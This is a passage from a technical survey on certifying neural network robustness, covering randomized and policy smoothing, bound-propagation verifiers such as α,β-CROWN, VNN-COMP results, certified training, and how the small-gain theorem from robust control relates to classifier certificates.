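More recent work leaves the question open for real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of image network with random weights. Training changes those weights, so the proof doesn't directly apply to trained networks.

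The objection hardly matters for a controller, because with five or twelve input dimensions the theorem is too weak to predict adversarial examples even when states fill much of their ranges, as they often do. Having few dimensions removes one reason to expect adversarial examples, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular controller has none.

### Norms and randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a network without looking inside it, so it works for networks that are too large for other methods. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To label x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. With two labels, the guarantee for g follows in five steps:

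1. Suppose f returns label A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half.
2. An attacker moves the input by δ, so the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A for more than half of them.
3. Nothing is known about f except p, so the proof has to allow for the worst classifier with that p. This is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which the attacker approaches by the shortest route.
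4. That boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, f returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ.
5. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues show that it can't be improved if p is all we know about f. The same flat boundaries appear in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.

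The formula for the certified radius in randomized smoothing doesn't include the number of inputs, and the method was the first to give certificates for full-size photographs. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test photographs, using a smoothed classifier that labelled 67% correctly without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%.

Dimension returns when the attacker can change every input by up to r. The total Euclidean change can then reach r√d, so the guarantee for each input is only R/√d. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16:

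| Inputs | Guaranteed change in every input |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.34 |
| 3,072 | 0.021 |
| 150,528 | 0.003 |

For the largest of these, a full-size photograph, 0.003 is less than one of the 255 steps in which image files usually store brightness.

Several researchers looked for noise that avoids this loss. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for a large family of noise distributions that treat each coordinate independently, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞, this is the same 1/√d. Gaussian noise is already as good as similar distributions, up to a constant factor, while noise spread evenly over a cube loses a factor of d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) concludes more broadly that no smoothing method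 that uses only the probability of the correct label can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius much above 1/√d.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates an earlier bound on the certified Euclidean radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric around zero. Roughly, the radius is less than 5/√d times the length that the noise stays below with probability p, where d is the number of input dimensions. A constant radius therefore requires the total amount of noise to grow with √d. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension, the length is about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ.

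A method can get around these limits by collecting more information about the classifier than p, but *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* cites one such algorithm that is 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, describes another that draws two sets of samples, and says there had been much theory about the problem but little work on solving it.

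### How much of this advantage a controller keeps

The large apparent gain for a network with five inputs, from 0.021 to 0.52, depends on σ and p being the same in both cases. There are several reasons to doubt that they are.

One difficulty is that the inputs have different units. For ACAS Xu, noise of 0.5 feet in the distance is negligible, while noise of 0.5 radians in a heading is 29 degrees. An engineer could rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. However, a certificate at the midpoint that covers changes of up to 0.52 in every input would then cover the entire input space, so the network would give the same advisory in every encounter.

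Using a different noise level for each input makes more sense. The certified set is then an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that equal Gaussian noise certifies only balls and that researchers have extended smoothing to other shapes. The engineer still has to choose the levels. In their balancing task, Wu and colleagues used the same noise level for all four inputs without rescaling them. The highest level, 0.1, is ten centimetres for the cart's position and nearly six degrees for the rod's angle.

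Images also tolerate far more noise than most controllers do. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can average out the noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that this effect grows with resolution. If each pixel is replaced by a b × b block of copies, averaging over the block lets σ grow by a factor of b. R and √d grow by the same factor, so the guarantee for each pixel stays the same. The 1/√d loss therefore matters most when additional inputs carry new information.

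The angle and speed of a rod are different quantities, so a controller cannot average them to reduce noise within one step. If the network with five inputs tolerates noise of only 0.02 instead of 0.5, the change in each input that the guarantee covers falls to 0.021, the same as for the small image.

Controllers with the same number of inputs can tolerate very different amounts of noise. Wu and colleagues tested controllers for two video games, Freeway and Pong, whose images have the same size. In Freeway, controllers from three of the training methods kept their scores with σ as high as 4, on pixel values between 0 and 1. In Pong, a suitable σ for almost all methods was between 0.01 and 0.03.

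Smoothing with too much noise can make a controller fail. For example, a controller might push the pendulum's rod back with a fixed acceleration of 2 radians per second squared, to the left or right depending on the measured angle, plus a damping term. It can recover from leans of up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. A smoothed version returns the average command over many noisy angles, which near upright is about −1.6/σ times the angle. In the simplified model of the pendulum, the size of that factor must exceed 10 to hold the rod up. With σ = 0.5 it is 3.2, so the rod falls, even though the smoothed command is provably insensitive to errors in the angle. Holding the rod up would require σ below 0.16 radians.

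Sampling takes time as well. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the smoothed classifier has to estimate it from samples. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies of the input, all classified the same way. A controller that acts 100 times a second would need almost 69,000 network evaluations per second. This is no obstacle for a network with a few hundred parameters, but it could be for one with millions.

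Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 0.1% per decision and 100 decisions a second, there could be one invalid certificate every ten seconds on average. Reducing this chance takes fairly little computation, since 2,062 unanimous copies lower it to one in a billion.

### Attacks that last a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of the task. A certificate for a single step guarantees that the action stays the same if the observation changes by less than some radius. If every step has a certificate with a radius larger than any change the attacker can make, the whole episode is safe. But one weak step is enough to break this guarantee. Suppose the radius is 0.3 at every step except one, where it is 0.05. An attacker who can wait for that step needs a change of just over 0.05. After the wrong action, the machine enters states that the original certificates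 didn't cover.

Smoothing has a further problem when the attacker adapts. An attacker who sees the first action learns something about the random noise behind it, and might change the second observation only if the rod has started to move left. Whether the second observation is shifted then varies between episodes, depending on the earlier noise. The proof for classifiers no longer applies, because it compares a Gaussian with a copy of itself shifted by a fixed amount.

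Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, repair the proof and certify the total reward directly. Their attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, measured as the Euclidean length of all the changes together, and can divide it freely between steps. The proof works backwards from the last step. Once the past is fixed, only the amount of budget that remains matters, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. The worst case doesn't change if the attacker merges the last two changes into one. Repeating this leaves a single change in one coordinate at the first step, which is a plain shift. If an episode reaches a given reward with probability p under noise alone, it still does so under attack with probability at least

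Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

With p = 0.99, the guarantee falls to 91% for a budget of σ and to 63% for a budget of 2σ. Such a guarantee permits a fair number of failures, which is acceptable in a game but usually not for a machine that can injure people.

Policy smoothing adds only one noise sample at each step, so the controller runs at its normal speed. The repeated sampling takes place beforehand. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy episodes for each estimate and tested four tasks:

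- Cartpole, the task of balancing a rod on a cart, has four inputs per observation.
- Mountain Car has two inputs per observation and lasts up to 999 steps.
- Freeway uses images of 84 by 84 pixels and ended after 250 steps.
- Pong uses images of the same size and ended after one goal, typically about 100 steps.

For Cartpole and this short version of Pong, the smoothed controller's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an unprotected controller earned under attack. The smoothed controllers earned much more under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. In Cartpole, an unprotected controller that saw the last five observations, 20 numbers in all, was much more vulnerable than one that saw only the latest observation of four numbers. Kumar and colleagues suggest the additional inputs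 are the likely cause.

CROP, also from 2021, certifies both single actions and total reward. It applies to controllers that estimate the future reward of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. For single actions, CROP averages these estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation. The certified radius depends on the gap between the best and second-best action. If their averages are 70% and 50% of the way up the range of possible values, the radius is about a quarter of σ. In Pong, the radius rose as the ball flew towards the controller's paddle, when the choice of action matters most, and dropped once the opponent had missed.

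CROP has a fast method and a thorough one for certifying total reward. The fast method runs 10,000 noisy episodes and ranks their scores. An attacker who can change each observation by up to ε can change a sequence of H observations by up to ε√H in total. If that total equals σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the median score under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 16th-percentile score without an attack. Over 500 steps, this allows a change of about σ/22 per step. Wu and colleagues state the bound for a fixed sequence of changes, and the theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives a bound of the same form for an attacker who adapts.

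The thorough method works out which actions an attacker could cause in each state, follows every resulting branch, and reports the lowest score it finds. It needs a deterministic environment, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. Statistical errors also accumulate, so at 95% confidence for each state, a result that depends on ten attacked states has a confidence of only about 60%. Wu and colleagues argue that a real attacker can usually disturb only a few steps.

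### Where low dimension stops helping

Few inputs don't make a network robust. A network with a single input x can compute

ReLU(1000·(x − 0.5)) − ReLU(1000·(x − 0.501))

The output of a network with a single input x can climb from 0 to 1 while x changes by one thousandth. A verifier will find such a steep rise quickly in one dimension, but finding it doesn't remove it from the network. Some of the ACAS Xu networks violated two of their ten requirements, even though they have only five inputs.

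Time also adds dimensions. An attacker who can change five inputs at every step controls 3,070 numbers after 614 steps (about six seconds at 100 steps a second), almost as many as a small colour image contains. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% success rate under noise, the success rate guaranteed by policy smoothing would then fall to one half if every input changed by only about 0.021 at every step.

This limit affected both smoothing methods in practice. Kumar and colleagues failed to obtain a useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 goals. Their bound allows for an environment in which one early disturbance affects every later reward, whereas the rounds of a real Pong game are nearly independent. Wu and colleagues ran their thorough method for 200 steps on the video games. On the balancing and driving tasks, which have the fewest inputs, rewards arrive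 so often that they ran it for only ten steps, so these tasks got the shortest guarantees.

Disturbances also add dimensions to the search. The pendulum has only two state variables, but a different gust of wind at each of 200 steps adds 200 unknown numbers, and splitting each gust's range in half once gives about 10⁶⁰ cases. Control methods avoid listing these cases by computing, one step at a time, a set that contains every state the pendulum could reach, though this set can become much larger than the true set of reachable states. An unknown constant, such as the friction in the hinge, adds only one dimension, but the method has to treat it as the same value at every step. If the friction can vary between steps, the method also covers motions that the real pendulum can't make.

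## Proving bounds on a network's output

A verifier that divides a region into boxes must still determine whether the specification holds in each box. Bound propagation computes a provable lower bound on the network's output over a box. If the specification requires the output to stay above zero and the bound is positive, the specification holds throughout the box. Bound propagation needs fewer changes than any other technique to move from image classifiers to control.

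A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how it works:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −2 and 2

The output is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 1 and stays there. The true minimum is therefore 0, and the task is to prove f(x) ≥ 0 without trying every x.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method gives each value a fixed lower and upper limit. Here x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, and x − 1 between −3 and 1. After the ReLUs, the first unit lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1. The smallest difference these limits allow is 0 − 1 = −1.

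That bound is sound, but too low to prove anything. It comes from setting the first unit to 0, which requires x ≤ −1, and the second to 1, which requires x = 2. Interval bounds don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same x. In deeper networks, they include more of these impossible combinations, so they usually get looser with every layer.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

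A tighter method bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves the link to x. Suppose a unit's input z lies between ℓ and u. If u ≤ 0, the unit always returns 0, and if ℓ ≥ 0, it always returns z. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The method known as CROWN combines these lines by working backwards from the output, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial:

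1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last layer.
2. To get a lower bound, replace each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. The input of each unit is a weighted sum of units in the layer before. Substitute these sums and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's own inputs remain. The result is a linear function that lies below the output everywhere in the box.
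5. Find the minimum of this function by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

Step 2 requires ℓ and u for every unit. The tightest bounds come from running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads to each unit. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

In the example, the second unit has weight −1 and an input between −3 and 1, so its upper line is (x + 2)/4. The first unit has weight 1 and contributes its lower line. Together they give

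f(x) ≥ α·(x + 1) − (x + 2)/4

With α = 0, the right-hand side is −x/4 − 1/2, which falls to −1 at x = 2. With α = 1, it is 3x/4 + 1/2, which falls to −1 at x = −2. Neither slope improves on the interval bound.

A slope of 1/4 does much better, because the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.25 everywhere. α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point. No slope can do better in this example, because the bound is 3α − 1 for slopes α below 1/4 and −α for slopes above it. The remaining error comes from the upper line, which is 0.25 at x = −1 although the second unit returns 0 there.

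### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by dividing the problem. Cutting the range at x = 0 gives two smaller ones:

- For x between −2 and 0, x − 1 is always negative, so the second unit returns 0. The first unit is never negative, so f(x) ≥ 0.
- For x between 0 and 2, x + 1 is always positive, so the first unit returns x + 1. The second unit's upper line is now x/2, so f(x) ≥ 1 + x/2, which is at least 1.

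This proves f(x) ≥ 0 on the whole range. After the cut, even interval bounds would have been enough.

The verifier could also split on the state of a neuron instead of the range. If the second unit is inactive, f(x) is ReLU(x + 1), which is never negative. If it is active, it returns x − 1, and the first unit returns at least x + 1, so f(x) ≥ 2. The choice of neuron matters, because splitting on the first unit without recalculating the second unit's limits leaves the bound at −0.25 in both cases. β-CROWN, the other half of the verifier's name, includes the conditions "active" and "inactive" in the backward pass.

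For a controller with few inputs, cutting one input's range narrows the limits of almost every unit. In an image classifier, each unit in the first layers sums over many pixel values, so halving the range of one value changes little, and there are far too many to halve them all, as the previous section showed. Splitting on a neuron instead removes that neuron's error entirely and tightens the limits in later layers. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks. Another tool, CORA, splits both at once.

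The choice of input to cut also matters. Cutting the longest side of the box is simple, but it compares quantities in different units. With unscaled ACAS Xu inputs, this rule would halve the distance range 14 times, from 60,760 feet to under 4, before it cut either of the two angles. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply the width of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and cut the side with the largest product. These products can be compared because they all have the units of the output.

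### From a network to a control loop

The backward pass works for any chain of simple operations, not just a neural network, as long as each operation has valid upper and lower bounding lines, or planes if it has two inputs.

For a product of x and y, the bounds follow from a short argument. If x is at least ℓx and y is at least ℓy, then (x − ℓx)(y − ℓy) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

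x·y ≥ ℓy·x + ℓx·y − ℓx·ℓy

If x ≥ ℓx and y ≥ ℓy, the product xy is at least ℓy x + ℓx y − ℓx ℓy, which is linear in x and y. The error of this bound is (x − ℓx)(y − ℓy), so halving the ranges of both x and y reduces the largest error to a quarter. On any interval between 0 and π, where sine curves downwards, the straight line joining the ends of the curve is a lower bound and any tangent to the curve is an upper bound.

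Combining the controller, the plant and the requirement in one calculation, known as a computation graph, also tightens the bounds. The pendulum's angular acceleration, for example, is 10·θ + u, where θ is the angle in radians and u is the command. Suppose θ is within 0.1 of upright and the verifier has shown that the network's command stays within 0.1 of −20·θ. Bounding the two parts separately gives ±1 for gravity and ±2.1 for the command, so the acceleration could be anywhere within ±3.1. In a single calculation with linear bounds, the terms in θ combine to −10·θ, and the acceleration stays within ±1.1. The separate bounds are looser because they include cases in which the rod leans left and the controller responds as if it leaned right.

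The verifier then has to prove that an expression F(x) is above 0 everywhere in a box, where F depends on the requirement. If the requirement is that the next angle stays below 10 degrees, F is 10 minus that angle. If the requirement is that an energy-like function falls at every step, F is the function's present value minus its next value. A disturbance such as wind becomes another input with its own range. If a condition involves rates of change, the verifier adds the steps of the gradient calculation to the graph and bounds them too.

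A specification can combine several such conditions. If they are joined by "and", the verifier proves each one separately. If they are joined by "or", it must prove at least one condition throughout each small box, but the condition can differ between boxes. For example, "if the state is within 1 of the target, then g(x) ≤ 0" can be rewritten as "the distance to the target is above 1, or g(x) ≤ 0", which lets a verifier that accepts only boxes prove a statement about a disc.

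Proofs of this kind usually need some margin. If the true minimum of F is exactly zero, as it is for the energy condition at the target, the computed lower bound may approach zero as the boxes shrink but never reach it. Users therefore allow a small tolerance or exclude a small region around the target, which then needs a separate argument.

### Other families of solvers

Other methods differ in the functions they accept and in what makes them slow:

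- **Mixed-integer programming** describes a ReLU network exactly. Each unstable unit gets a variable δ that is 0 or 1, and its output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ and y ≤ z − ℓ·(1 − δ). If δ is 1, these conditions force y = z, and if δ is 0, they force y = 0. This works for ReLU networks and linear plants, but a sine has to be replaced by straight pieces first. In the worst case, the running time doubles with every unstable unit. If δ can also take fractional values, the conditions reduce to the straight-line bounds above, and the example gives −0.25 again.
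- **Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT)** combines logical search with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex and its successor Marabou specialise in networks made of linear pieces. dReal accepts sines, exponentials and products, so it can handle the whole closed loop. It divides the space of variables into boxes too, but it works on a general processor and becomes slow for large networks.
- **Semidefinite programming** can represent relations between pairs of units, which separate lines for each unit miss. The price is a matrix with a row and a column for every unit. For 300 units it has about 45,000 different entries, and for 10,000 units about 50 million.
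- **Sum-of-squares programming** proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1. It needs no splitting, but the network and the plant must be polynomials or have polynomial approximations, and the number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree.

Li and colleagues say the older methods scale poorly partly because they make limited use of graphics processors. The competitions provide little direct evidence on this, because neither dReal nor a semidefinite solver is among the ranked tools of 2025 or 2026. The families of methods also overlap. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, combines an SMT-style search with bounds on the network, and α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, along with the bounds it has already computed.

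No single tool was best at everything in earlier years. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a comparison of verifiers, found that the leading tools complemented each other. In the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not.

### What the competitions show

Eight teams submitted tools to VNN-COMP 2025. One withdrew, and the organisers ranked the other seven on 16 regular benchmarks, with nine more in an extended track. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional score, so a benchmark with 32 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools must finish within the time limit but earn no extra points for speed.

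The table shows how many problems the four highest-ranked tools solved, by either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 183 |
| Two-level lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
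| Small images (cifar100) | 3,072 | 200 | 129 | 112 | 86 | 10 |
| Larger images (tinyimagenet) | 9,408 | 200 | 175 | 153 | 103 | 5 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much verification tools have improved. In 2017, Reluplex took hours to check some of these properties and left several undecided. In 2025, three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Dimension explains only part of the gap between the first three rows and the last two. The image benchmarks exclude pictures that plain CROWN could already verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Most of the image networks are also much larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but size can't explain the whole gap. Some lattice networks have 67 million parameters and only two inputs, and all four tools solved every one.

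The number of inputs that can vary seems to affect how hard a problem is to solve more than the size of the network does. In another benchmark, networks with up to 68 million parameters generate a picture of a road from five numbers and then estimate the distance to the vehicle in the picture. Three tools solved all 21 problems. For a photograph classifier with 150,528 inputs, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems, but some of these allowed only a single pixel to change.

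Under the main rules, the tool NNV received credit for 190 proofs on the cifar100 benchmark, far more than α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN also received credit for 29 counterexamples, and the benchmark has only 200 problems, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 of them. A counterexample near the boundary can violate the specification on one computer and satisfy it on another because of rounding. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and its score on this benchmark fell to zero.

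A separate benchmark checks whether verifiers are sound in practice, since a program can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. The α,β-CROWN team built 50 problems that each have a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is probably due to a bug. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

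In the 2026 edition, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems with one wrong answer. A new tool, vibecheck, came close behind, solving 3,108 with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples.

The 2026 results also give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, the minimal tool that computes bounds but never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap is due to SuperSimple having results for only 17 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

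The 2026 competition also introduced a specification format that can express nonlinear conditions and comparisons between several networks or several runs of the same network. An adaptive cruise-control benchmark and two new ACAS Xu benchmarks depend on it.

### New kinds of network and uncertainty

NNV also takes part in competitions for closed-loop systems. Instead of bounding a function from below, it carries the whole set of possible values forward through the network. It represents this set as a star set, which contains every point of the form

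c + t₁·v₁ + … + tₘ·vₘ

where c is a centre, each v is a direction, and the numbers t satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear layer turns one star set into another without any error. Units that share an input also share the same t, so the relation between them survives, as it does with linear bounds.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which adds star sets for video, three-dimensional scans, networks that work on graphs such as power grids, and uncertain weights. The new version can also check fairness properties. NNV has supported control loops since its first version.

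Support for uncertain weights is probably NNV3's most useful addition for controllers. A small onboard processor may store each weight with only 8 bits, so the network it runs differs slightly from the one the engineer verified. Tumlin and colleagues tested a digit classifier in which every weight of one layer could be off by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, roughly the rounding error at 8 bits. NNV3 proved the label correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Allowing errors in several layers, or in very wide ones, makes the calculation much slower, and the tool doesn't yet model rounding in the arithmetic itself.

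NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for exact analysis. It samples inputs and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, which can be useful evidence but doesn't certify every point of a set.

### Training networks for verification

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds while the network is still learning. An ordinary classifier learns by reducing a loss that depends on its margins, the correct label's lead in score over each wrong label j. Certified training replaces each margin with m_j, its proven lower bound over the whole perturbation ball:

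loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), summed over all wrong labels j

With one wrong label and a margin of 2 at the original image, the ordinary loss is about 0.13. If the proven margin over the ball is only −1, the certified loss is about 1.31, which pushes training much harder to change the weights. The proven margin is never larger than the true one, so the certified loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss at any point in the ball. Training can reduce it by making the network more robust or by making the bounds tighter. Many methods use interval bounds because they take little compute, and combine the certified loss with the loss on ordinary or attacked images.

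For image classifiers, the cost in accuracy is large. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained with a recent method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes:

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
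| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the standard-width network, training for the larger radius lowers the accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy at 2/255, but it may not be less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more of its images. If all the undecided cases were robust, it would reach 74.6%, ahead of the standard-width network's 72.6%.

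The loss may be smaller for controllers, for three reasons. Their networks are often small, so the bounds used in training loosen over fewer layers. When there are only a few inputs, a verifier can also split their ranges finely after training, so the network doesn't have to be provable from one rough bound. And a controller usually has some freedom, since many different commands may keep the pendulum's rod up.

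Whether this works depends on what the loss penalises. A loss that only limits how strongly the pendulum's command reacts to errors in the angle, an approach designed for classifiers, could reduce the controller's factor from 20 to below the 10 it needs to hold the rod up. A loss that penalises violations of the closed-loop requirement avoids this problem, because a controller that lets the rod fall violates the requirement.

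The competition results can't confirm that controllers lose less performance under certified training. The safety-certificate benchmark includes an initial and a fine-tuned version for each task, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve problems and refuted the other six. That split is consistent with successful fine-tuning, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well the controllers do their jobs. A fair test would train the same controller with and without the certified loss, then compare tracking error or energy use as well as the share of states for which the requirement is proven. Until such comparisons cover a range of machines, a smaller drop in performance is a reasonable expectation for some controllers but hasn't been established for control in general.

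## How robust control theory relates to the robustness of classifiers

Robust control is the part of control engineering that deals with plants whose equations are only partly known. Most of its core results date from the 1960s to the 1990s, before anyone studied adversarial examples. Like robustness certificates, they concern the worst case over a set of possibilities. The two fields also share a central quantity, gain, since a Lipschitz constant is a kind of gain. For a classifier with a given margin, a smaller Lipschitz constant is always better, but a controller may need a larger one.

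### Gain and the small-gain theorem

A signal is a sequence of values over time, such as all the commands a controller issues in one run. Its size is

‖u‖ = √(|u(0)|² + |u(1)|² + |u(2)|² + …)

The gain of a system that starts at rest is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size.

The Lipschitz constant L of a network π is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so ‖π(x) − π(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. Suppose two signals pass through a network whose output at each step depends only on the input at that step. At every step, the squared difference between the outputs is at most L² times the squared difference between the inputs, so the same holds for the sums over time. L is therefore also the gain from differences between input signals to differences between output signals, which control engineers call the incremental gain. If the network maps zero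 to zero, its ordinary gain is also at most L.

George Zames published the small-gain theorem in 1966. Take a plant with gain γ, a controller with gain L, and a disturbance w that adds to the command u:

1. The plant amplifies its total input by at most γ, so ‖x‖ ≤ γ·(‖u‖ + ‖w‖).
2. The controller amplifies the state by at most L, so ‖u‖ ≤ L·‖x‖.
3. Together, these give ‖x‖ ≤ γL·‖x‖ + γ·‖w‖.
4. If γL is below 1, it follows that ‖x‖ ≤ γ·‖w‖/(1 − γL).

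The proof applies these steps to signals cut off after N time steps, to avoid assuming in advance that ‖x‖ is finite. The final bound is the same for every N. A signal shrinks each time it travels round the loop, so a finite disturbance has a finite effect. The theorem also covers nonlinear and time-varying components, because the proof uses only their gains.

### The classifier's version

If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who changes its input by δ moves its scores by a Euclidean distance of at most L·‖δ‖. Let m be the correct label's margin over its closest rival. The shortest move that closes this gap lowers one score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which is a distance of m/√2. The label therefore cannot change if the input change is smaller than m/(√2·L), the certified radius. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, this radius is about 0.14. Fazlyab,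 Robey and colleagues (2019) prove this bound in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* and use it to certify classifiers of handwritten digits.

| | Classifier | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| What can vary | the input, within a distance ε | the disturbance, and any component with a known limit on its gain |
| Worst case | the shortest change that lets another score catch up | a signal that returns from a trip round the loop undiminished |
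| Certificate | L·ε < m/√2 | γ·L < 1 |
| Why the test can be too strict | L is the steepest slope anywhere, in any direction | a gain contains no information about sign or timing |

Neither test can be improved if L is all we know about the network. Some function with constant L and margin m changes its label at a distance of exactly m/(√2·L), and for many plants, some controller with a gain of 1/γ keeps the loop from settling. The tests are usually conservative for a particular network, because it is rarely the worst one with that L.

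### A plant that settles on its own

The conservatism can be large even with a single state variable. Consider

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + u(k)

Without a command, x shrinks by a tenth at every step. A constant command of 1 drives x towards 10, and no command of magnitude at most 1 drives it further, so the gain from the command u to x is 10. The small-gain theorem therefore proves stability only for controllers with a Lipschitz constant below 0.1.

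With the controller u = −k·x, each step multiplies the state by 0.9 − k. The loop is stable when this factor lies between −1 and 1, so k can take any value between −0.1 and 1.9. The theorem covers a tenth of that range, from −0.1 to 0.1, because its proof uses only the controller's gain, which has no sign. The proof therefore has to allow for both u = 0.1·x and u = −0.1·x, which have the same gain, even though the first cancels the plant's natural decay and the second speeds it up.

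A sector condition keeps the sign. It requires the command to lie between 0 and −1.9·x, so that the controller always pushes towards zero and never too hard. As an inequality, this is −u·(u + 1.9x) ≥ 0. The decrease in x² over one step is

x² − (0.9x + u)² = (20/19)·[−u·(u + 1.9x)] + (1/19)·(u + 1.9x)²

The sector condition ensures that the bracket isn't negative, and the last term is a square, so the state never grows, and it shrinks unless u is exactly −1.9x. This proves stability for every k from 0 up to, but not including, 1.9, and for nonlinear controllers within the same limits.

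### A plant that needs its controller

Now replace 0.9 with 1.1:

x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k)

A controller that always returns the same command has a Lipschitz constant L of 0, so no error in its input can change its output, but the plant diverges from every starting state except one. Any two trajectories move apart if L is below 0.1, because the plant multiplies the distance between them by 1.1 at each step and the controller can reduce that factor by at most L. The controller u = −k·x stabilises the plant only for k between 0.1 and 2.1.

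As with the pendulum earlier, an engineer wants a small closed-loop gain from disturbance to state, rather than an insensitive controller. That gain is 10 with k = 0.2 and 1 with k = 1.1, so the more sensitive controller makes the machine less sensitive to disturbances.

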